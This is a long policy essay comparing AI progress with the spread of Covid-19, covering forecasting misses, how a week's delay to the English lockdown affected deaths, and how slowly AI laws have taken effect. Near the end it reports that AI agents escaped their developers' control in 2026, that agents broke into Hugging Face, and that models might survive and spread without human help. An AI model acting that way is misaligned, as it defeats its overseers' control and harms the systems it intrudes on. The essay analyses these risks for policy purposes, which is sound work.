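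Grace also points out that societies have often responded to dangers without any single alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer, others investigated, and a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA experiments also began with a few people and grew, although some scientists opposed restrictions to the end. She expects concern about AI to grow in the same uneven way.

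Events since then fit her account fairly well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to build the tools for managing the speed of AI development. In 2023, Wiblin declined to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause. He has since changed his mind without anything resembling a fire alarm, and now thinks the benefits of slowing down are close to outweighing the downsides.

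But Yudkowsky was right that experts would keep disagreeing about how near the danger is. Wiblin says opinions in the industry range from 2028 to 25 years away.

Grace's most practical point is that people build fire alarms. A cautious rule is easier to write long before an emergency, because its author won't seem panicked. For AI, the equivalent would be a trigger rule, a commitment made in advance to take a specific action when a measurement reaches a stated level.

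### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to make predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, researchers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions.

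Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Unlikely things sometimes happen, and these four results are too closely related to count as independent failures. Still, the superforecasters were further off, which suggests that general forecasting skill was a poor substitute for knowing the field.

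An algorithm that extended each current trend did at least as well as the individual forecasters across the tournament's 38 questions, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. People who forecast the near future accurately were no more or less worried about the long run than the others, so their accuracy doesn't help us decide whom to believe about catastrophe.

Extending a trend can also produce too low a forecast. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best AI models would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she predicted a higher figure because recent progress had perhaps been faster. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about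 12 hours.

In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour figure alone is weak evidence for such a large revision, because its margin of error runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her other reasons were that Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that AI agents had written a web browser and other programs that would take people weeks or months. Since METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, it may never be clear how good either forecast was.

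Unlike the Swiss students, Cotra assumed exponential growth from the start. If she made an error, it was choosing too low a growth rate, and teaching people about compounding would not prevent that.

Dario Amodei's comments in 2026 also show that someone can predict exponential growth and still not be ready for it. Early in the year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. In September he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, "I don't think I fully just appreciated what it would actually be like" when progress was so fast. If both statements are accurate, he foresaw the speed but not what it would be like to live through. The CBS interview came just after he published an essay calling for slower progress, so the admission also helped his case.

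### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median prediction for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it turned out to be. So forecasters don't always underestimate how fast a technology will grow, and correcting for exponential growth bias by raising every growth forecast will sometimes make the forecasts less accurate.

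Some AI forecasts have also been too fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the detailed predictions in the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%. At 75%, an advance that the scenario expected to take nine months takes a year. The error is modest for such a dramatic forecast, though the group graded its own work and the result depends on which measures it includes.

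Their biggest miss was expecting AI to become much more prominent in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor choice. They had also expected China to combine its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

A 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, has held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it garbled in places but basically reasonable as a history of the years that followed. The blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

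Opinion can also swing much more than the technology does. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, moved its expected dates for AGI later because the year had not brought unusually fast progress. Redwood then moved them earlier in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, after several new models did better than expected at software engineering. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and said they would need another decade. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

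The same reversal affected Wiblin, who spent weeks preparing a video on why experts had come to expect AGI later, only for many of them to change their minds by the time he released it. Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at about the same pace since September 2024. People seem to have been reacting to how the latest models felt to use, and the trend would have been a better guide.

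Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had expected more progress in 2025 than there was, but it similarly advises them not to change their views much as a result.

People who take exponential growth seriously can still extrapolate it far beyond the point where it could plausibly continue. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it did in the first months of 2026, it would equal the world's current economic output in early 2028. He doesn't expect that to happen.

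### The cost of early alarms

Early warnings will often be false alarms even when they are well judged. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million in damage. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the damage is above 5%, so someone who correctly recommends it at 10% will see nothing happen nine times out of ten. If the chance is 10% every year, there is a 59% probability that five years pass without any damage, and by then many people will have stopped listening.

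Grace had this experience with real fire alarms. She fled an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was fairly unconcerned about fire.

A precise date makes the problem worse. The title *AI 2027* fixed one year in readers' minds, but Eli Lifland, another of its authors, had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that codes better than the best people. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers soon changed again, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but it can look like guesswork to an outsider. These examples don't show how much trust the group lost.

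Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction that AI will outperform the most capable people and work alone for days or weeks at a time. If that AI arrives late, critics may treat the missed date as proof that the warnings about its dangers were wrong too, but it could be just as dangerous in 2029.

Forecasters can limit the damage from false alarms by giving probabilities. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, so critics can't fairly accuse her of a false alarm if that doesn't happen. Forecasters can also tie a warning to a measurement instead of a year. "Test for this danger once AI agents can complete week-long tasks" remains good advice even if those agents arrive three years late.

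## What a week's delay cost in the Covid-19 epidemic

People who want early action on AI often compare it with the first months of Covid-19. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* says the philosopher Will MacAskill makes this comparison. While the press was telling readers that 300 infections outside China were no cause for alarm, many people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, were predicting millions of infections, based on how fast cases were growing rather than how many there were.

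England's first wave is a good test of how much harm delay does, because the dates of the government's measures are on record and researchers have spent years arguing about what earlier measures would have done.

### What the UK inquiry found

On 16 March 2020, the UK government advised people to keep their distance from others and asked households with symptoms to stay at home. On 23 March it announced a compulsory lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025, concluded that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

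The inquiry also found that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or perhaps unnecessary. At the least, officials would have had time to see whether the restrictions were working. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month" and said she does not advocate lockdowns.

The estimate covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's death toll of 227,000 over the whole pandemic.

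### Where the 48% comes from

The inquiry's figure matches a result in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The team, at Imperial College London, simulated the epidemic in seven English regions, tracking how people in each age group became infected and then recovered, went to hospital or died. They adjusted the simulation until it fit records of deaths, hospital admissions and tests, then reran it with lockdown a week earlier and a week later. In the simulation, deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 with the earlier lockdown and rose to 132,800 with the later one. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths for the earlier lockdown.

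Simple arithmetic gives a bigger effect. If infections double every three days, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about five, in a week. Stopping the growth a week earlier would cut infections and deaths by about 80%.

A doubling time of three days is probably too short for mid-March. Neil Ferguson, one of the Imperial team, later put it at between 3.7 and 4.2 days in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). On his figures, acting a week earlier would have meant a reduction of 68% to 73%. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, estimated a faster early growth rate, which implies a doubling time of 2.7 days.

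*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) got almost the same answer from a simpler model. Confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day at first and 6% a day after the voluntary measures took effect, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. In the model, starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier reduced cases by 74%. This is what one would expect, since seven days of 21% growth multiply cases by 3.8.

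Knock and colleagues changed only the date of the lockdown. The government was already advising people to reduce contact by 16 March, so infections were growing more slowly during the week they removed. Their result is consistent with a doubling time of seven to eight days. Care homes probably lowered the figure further, because they accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths by August and the virus kept spreading inside them after the lockdown had reduced infections elsewhere.

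Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated that acting one week earlier in the United States would have prevented 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths up to 3 May, according to Arnold and colleagues. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89% of both.

| Calculation | What moves a week earlier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 days | The end of growth | 80% |
| Doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days | The end of growth | 68–73% |
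| Arnold and colleagues, England | Voluntary measures and lockdown | 74% of cases |
| Knock and colleagues, England | Lockdown only | About 48% of deaths |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman, United States | Control measures | 54% of deaths |

Starting a week earlier would also have shortened the lockdown. Arnold and colleagues estimate that England would then have needed 35 days instead of 69 to bring daily cases down to their 1 June level. Cases rose much faster than they fell, so each day of delay added almost five days of lockdown. Knock and colleagues warn, however, that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come sooner.

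### Whether infections were already falling

All these estimates assume that the measures caused the slowdown. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020), the statistician Simon Wood disputes this for the lockdown. He worked backwards from daily deaths, using studies of how long people take to die after infection, and found that fatal infections were already falling before the lockdown began on 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they started falling only a day or two later.

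*Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) then rebuilt the Imperial model. The original model let the trend in transmission change only at 12 chosen dates, mostly the dates of government measures. Wood and Wit let it change at any time and corrected two of the disease's time intervals. An epidemic shrinks when R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below one. In their version, R probably fell below one some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the Imperial model gives no sound basis for saying how many people an earlier lockdown would have saved.

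*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood et al., 2024) adds evidence from a random sample of the English population. Researchers had asked people in the sample who had antibodies when their symptoms started, and the answers again pointed to a peak in infections before the lockdown. The paper also criticises the argument that lockdowns must work because infections rose until governments imposed them and then fell. Governments use lockdowns as a last resort, while cases are still rising, and every wave ends eventually, so the same pattern would appear even if lockdowns did nothing.

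Other statisticians published replies. One argued that the early peak comes partly from Wood's modelling assumptions, and that he should test it against other data, such as records of people's movements. In another reply, Wyse, Temfack and colleagues (2025) asked whether his method might blur sudden changes. It assumes infections change smoothly, so if a lockdown cut them overnight, the fitted curve might start to fall too early. Wood and Wit had partly answered this by showing that making their smoothing four times weaker did not change the result. Wyse and colleagues also noted that Wood's method relies on a study from July 2020, so nobody could have used it in this form when ministers had to decide.

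Even if R was already below one, a lockdown could still have saved lives by making infections fall faster. Wood doesn't claim it had no effect. *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) illustrates this with the lockdown of early 2021. Deaths fell by 28% a week, and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. If deaths had fallen by only 10% a week, the total would have been about 65,100. But 95% of the actual deaths came in the first 60 of those days, so keeping the lockdown going after that did much less good.

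Some critics reject the 23,000 figure. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites an analysis of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study, which found that excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. These findings are a good reason to doubt that every lockdown had a large effect. They are weaker evidence about the effect of locking down a week earlier in England, because countries differed in how fast the virus was spreading when they acted and in how much people had already changed their behaviour.

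The inquiry's figure of 23,000 is best read as a rough estimate that depends on the lockdown having caused most of the fall. If Wood is right, that figure is too high, but the inquiry's other finding becomes more plausible, because milder measures and people's own caution would have been enough to turn the epidemic around. The same changes a week earlier would have come when there were far fewer infections.

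*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of the island of Ireland, found that locking down a week earlier would have substantially reduced hospital admissions in most cases. The result was inconclusive for the second lockdown, and people had already been reducing their contacts before it began. A lockdown adds less when people are already cautious. A government can announce a lockdown earlier, but it can't count on people being as cautious before they have seen the danger.

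### How far AI resembles an epidemic

AI progress is fast for a technology but slow compared with the spread of the virus. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow by about 4% in a week. They take seven to eight months to grow as much as infections did in one week of mid-March 2020, on Ferguson's figures. Governments therefore have more time to respond to AI, but the tools they use are also slower. If a law takes two years to have an effect, time horizons grow in that time by about as much as infections would have grown during a three-week delay to lockdown.

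The claim that a week's delay doubled the death toll has no direct equivalent in AI. In an epidemic, the growing quantity is infections, which are themselves harmful. Knock and colleagues estimate that about 1% of people infected early in the first wave died, so halving infections roughly halved deaths. An AI system's time horizon does not itself harm anyone, and although halving it would delay a dangerous threshold by 131 days, nobody can convert that delay into a number of lives.

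Late action could also reverse the epidemic. Knock and colleagues estimate that R fell from 2.8 at the start to 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown, and infections fell. A pause in AI development would stop the growth, but developers would not forget what they had learned and could not recall open-weight models. Acting late is therefore worse for AI, because a government can't return to a safer level by acting more forcefully later. But the saving of five days of lockdown for each day of earlier action does not carry over to AI, because it came from the slow fall in cases, and a pause would produce no such fall.

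Ferguson says that by September 2020 ministers had forgotten that infections rebound when governments lift suppression measures. AI developers might similarly catch up after a pause. Delaying infections was so valuable partly because vaccines arrived within a year, so people who had avoided the virus until then could get vaccinated before being exposed. A delay in AI is more valuable if safety research or better defences will be ready by the end of it, but nobody can promise that they will.

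Feedback on the epidemic was slow compared with its growth. Half of those who died did so more than 23 days after infection, by which time unchecked infections would have grown roughly 50- to 80-fold. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* concludes that such growth leaves effectively no time to learn about a disease before deciding. Evaluators can test a new AI model within weeks, while time horizons grow by about 17% a month, so they can learn about capabilities in time if their tests are hard enough. Learning whether a safety rule works is much harder, because when a rule prevents a rare disaster, there is no falling death count to observe.

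One lesson from Covid is to start measuring before making a decision. Wood argues that testing random samples of people before the lockdown would have shown more clearly whether the milder measures were working. Without those tests, officials had to rely on models and on case counts from whoever happened to get tested.

Epidemiologists also understood the mechanism. The virus spreads from person to person, and its growth has to slow when it runs out of people to infect. Even so, in early March they misjudged how fast it was spreading, and five years later statisticians were still arguing about when infections peaked. AI progress depends on investment, chips and new ideas, and no comparable theory predicts how long they will keep growing. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that continued exponential growth is less certain for AI than it was for Covid.

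The danger also helped to slow the virus, because frightened people stayed at home. Ferguson notes that Sweden got R below one with largely voluntary measures. But success in AI tends to attract more investment, which speeds up progress. A government can't rely on a similar voluntary slowdown unless something frightens investors or developers.

The biggest difference between Covid and AI is that nobody wanted more infections. The downsides of acting early on Covid came from the measures themselves, such as closed schools and lost work. Slowing AI has downsides of that kind too, but it also delays whatever good the technology would do, including medical advances that could save lives. So "act fast and have no regrets" is poorer advice for AI, particularly for measures that stop development rather than test for dangers. Even for Covid, Ferguson says, nobody formally weighed the downsides of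 over-reacting against those of under-reacting.

The case for preparing in advance is the one that best applies to AI, because it doesn't depend on AI growing like a virus. None of the UK's four governments had planned for a lockdown or for how to leave one. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, they also paid too little attention to the possibility of a second wave. In autumn 2020, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown at that stage. Ministers in England had seen exponential growth only six months earlier, but they introduced weak restrictions, let cases rise and locked the country down again on 5 November.

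## How long laws and company safeguards have taken

A government can order a lockdown within days, but most AI laws have taken years. This delay is the response time L in the deadline formula, and past laws give a rough idea of it. A law has no single moment of decision, so this section measures the delay from the first formal proposal to the date a rule takes effect.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, have had duties since August 2025. The Commission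 has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The power to fine came 64 months after the proposal. If AI time horizons double every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues first measured, they double about nine times in that period, growing roughly 500-fold.

This doesn't mean the Act was 500 times out of date by then, because many of its rules have little to do with how long a task AI can complete. A ban on scraping people's faces from the internet, for example, makes as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one. The count also starts too early for general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal did not cover them. The Council's text of December 2022 did, and the duties took effect 32 months after that text and the power to fine 44 months after it.

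The count matters more for definitions and tests that drafters base on the AI systems of their day.

Officials also missed several of the Act's deadlines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a code of practice for general-purpose models, due in May 2025, came out ten weeks late. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but about a year later only a few had notified the Commission of their contact points. Guidance on reporting serious incidents, also due in August 2025, was still unfinished.

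The longest wait is for the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days before that deadline, delayed them until December 2027, 80 months after the original proposal. For AI in products such as toys and medical devices, the rules are now due to apply from August 2028.

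### American states and Congress

A California state senator introduced a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have made developers liable if their models caused "critical harms", required them to be able to shut their models down completely, and made cloud companies monitor customers' AI development, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law based on transparency, which took effect in January 2026. California took 23 months to go from its first bill to a binding rule, and 15 of those months came after the veto.

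Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. Its text was "severely weakened" along the way, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

Later states could build on this work. In May 2026 the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which has the same transparency requirements as the California and New York laws and adds outside audits, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. This looks like the step-by-step approach that Collingridge favoured, but the steps came only months apart, so legislators had little time to learn from each one. California's law had been in effect for five months when the Illinois House voted.

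Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of three current proposals, but identifies timing as its biggest problem. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. At METR's rate since 2023, time horizons double about four times in 18 months, growing 18-fold. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but would at first have to do so without most of the bill's testing system.

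### Faster responses

Some responses have taken only weeks. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. They had 60 days to work out how to identify models with dangerous hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to them. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

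A May draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days with each model before other partners got access. The final order allows up to 30. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that many companies wanted a shorter review because AI was developing so quickly. Rapid growth can therefore be an argument for less scrutiny as well as earlier scrutiny. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 61% in 90 days and 17% in 30, so a long review would hold back a model for a large part of its useful life.

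The US government acted even faster on 12 June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

Companies can also act quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* reports that by 15 October, six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, about three months after the signing, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

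The table compares these response times with the doubling time of AI time horizons. The last column is blank for periods that began in 2021 because the faster rate covers only models released since 2023.

| Response | Period | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to fines for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 64 | 9.1 | |
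| EU AI Act, proposal to main high-risk rules | April 2021 to December 2027 | 80 | 11.4 | |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, from Council text | December 2022 to August 2025 | 32 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| California, SB 1047 introduced to SB 53 in effect | February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| New York, RAISE Act introduced to in effect | March 2025 to January 2027 | 22 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| SAFE AI Act, start-up period only | After passage | 18 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
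| US order, Mythos announcement to deadline for early-access scheme | April to August 2026 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | September to October 2026 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

None of the fast responses needed a new law. A president or a company could decide alone, or a few companies could agree among themselves. The executive order gave tasks to existing agencies, the suspension relied on existing export controls, and METR already had staff who knew how to evaluate models.

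The fast measures are also easier to undo. The suspension was binding but lasted less than three weeks. The others depend mostly on companies' cooperation, and a later president can cancel an executive order. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that the executive branch can move very quickly but is too "capricious" to rely on.

Members of Congress took seven weeks to turn part of a 269-page discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any issue. They introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, but more than four months later it had not become law and a revised version was under discussion.

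Companies release some safeguards at the same time as the model they are meant for. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological or similar weapons. All three had already published policies that called for stronger safeguards as models became more capable, which gave them a starting point.

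### Whether early rules missed their target

The EU's AI Act is the best-known example of an early rule that missed something important. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose AI (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, 2024). It sorted AI systems by intended use, so a tool for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. Sorting by use doesn't work well for a model with thousands of possible uses. *A law for foundation models* suggests that officials overlooked these models because the technology was still niche when the Commission prepared the law in 2019 and 2020.

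Legislators then had to change the bill during negotiations. The Council added a section on general-purpose systems in December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. Parliament added rules for "foundation models" in June 2023, and negotiators were considering further categories that December, according to the law firm CMS.

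The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, and others warned about the gap in the AI Act in August 2021, though people often say that ChatGPT exposed it when OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, the institute's account in Tech Policy Press, argues that the Act adapted rather than broke. The dates offer some support for this, since the Council approved the Act's new section only days after ChatGPT came out and must have begun drafting it earlier.

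Starting early may have saved time. The Commission proposed the law 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. If it had waited for ChatGPT and then taken just as long, the duties for general-purpose models would have begun in about March 2027 instead of August 2025. But a bill drafted later might have been better designed and quicker to negotiate, so 19 months is only a rough estimate of the time saved.

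Fixed computing thresholds are likely to become outdated as developers need less computing power to reach a given ability. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which is not law, would cover any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls three-fold a year, the low estimate cited earlier, developers could match a model at the threshold with a tenth of the computing power after about two years. At the high estimate of 60-fold, this would take about seven months. The rule would still cover the largest models but miss smaller ones as capable as those it was written to cover.

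The delay to the EU's high-risk rules could also be a sign that legislators acted too early. Companies would have had to comply before the technical standards explaining how were ready. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the aim was to have those standards ready first and that the EU was not backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same report mentions lobbying by large technology firms and pressure from Washington. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later start date does not fix.

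The delay gives companies 16 more months to launch hiring or credit-scoring systems that may stay outside the rules for years. As Legal 500 explains, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly.

The EU can also amend the Act quickly, as it did with the Digital Omnibus, which took about nine months. During the negotiations, Parliament added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. In this case, the harm was already visible and legislators were already working on a suitable bill.

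European experts disagreed about whether the Act came too early or too late. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Delphi study, which collects expert opinions through several rounds of questionnaires. The study had 29 participants, including policymakers and researchers, and ran two rounds in mid-2024. One participant noted that many people saw the Act as rushed and too early, even though it took years to draft. Others worried that if governments wait until a technology is widely used, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change.

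In the first round, 18 of the 22 respondents thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One dissenter called the idea that regulation always lags behind innovation an old argument that is "not universally true", and argued that the law sets out society's values and new technologies have to fit them. This reasoning is persuasive for a ban on social scoring, but less so for a safety test, which has to work on the models developers are building.

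The panel was small, with only two people from industry in the first round, and it gave opinions rather than measurements of how well laws perform. Its most useful finding is that, for keeping a law up to date, more participants considered enforcement resources important (84% in the second round) than a definition of AI that is not tied to a particular technology (61%). Europe's later trouble with missing standards and authorities suggests that the panel was right to stress implementation. One participant also warned against relying on voluntary promises, saying that AI companies in the UK had not provided the early access for testing that they had committed to.

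### What late rules have cost

The harm from acting late has been limited so far. In 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control and malicious users carried out cyberattacks with AI tools, but none of these incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The European Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August, just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that having this power earlier would have prevented the break-in.

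California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. That requirement looks more sensible after the escapes of 2026 than it did to many critics in 2024. But being able to shut down a model helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and the bill's other provisions might have done harm.

Governments that lack suitable laws can also end up improvising. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that US federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. When the government wanted to stop two models in June, it used export controls, which Congress did not design to assess the safety of AI models. This resembles the blunt, hurried response that Ord expects from governments that wait too long.

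Even the experts who write reports for policymakers have struggled to keep up. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, with new editions planned every year. By October, Bengio and colleagues had decided that this was too slow and published an interim update. They explain that between January and August, the time horizon of the best models grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours, doubling at least every 4.4 months. Over the year, the leading models' success rate at exploiting real software vulnerabilities in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30%.

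At METR's rate since 2023, time horizons grow only 2.6-fold in six months, so a mid-year update can give policymakers a much more accurate picture. It gives them evidence up to six months sooner, but a law like New York's would still not take effect for another 22 months.

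## Policy analyses of closing options and prepared responses

Delays in lawmaking matter more if late laws are ineffective. Some researchers think they often would be, because AI progress is removing the tools governments would need to slow it down. Other people agree that time is short but conclude that it is already too late to bother.

### Which options disappear

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers advocate an international halt to progress toward superintelligence. He asks whether major governments could still restrain AI if they one day decided it had become too dangerous, which is a narrower question than whether to halt.

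He first describes how they might do so. They would ban training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips as they leave the factory. They would also restrict research that lets developers do more with fewer chips, and allow rival countries to check all of this.

The plan concentrates on training because a big training run is hard to hide. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters.

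Barnett lists 15 developments that could take the option away and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less training compute; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can survive and spread without human help |
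| Difficult | Spread of existing chips; chip production in many places; training across scattered small clusters; failure of research restrictions; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to cheat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Three of the four reversible developments are political, while all five of the nearly irreversible ones are technical. For example, a government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but no one can undo the discovery of a better algorithm.

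Barnett argues that merely developing a dangerous model is hard to reverse because its owner could delete it but couldn't prove having done so. Training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and the best open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to show a rival that every copy is gone. This argument is strong for treaties between states that distrust each other, but weaker for one government dealing with its own companies, because the government may not need certainty.

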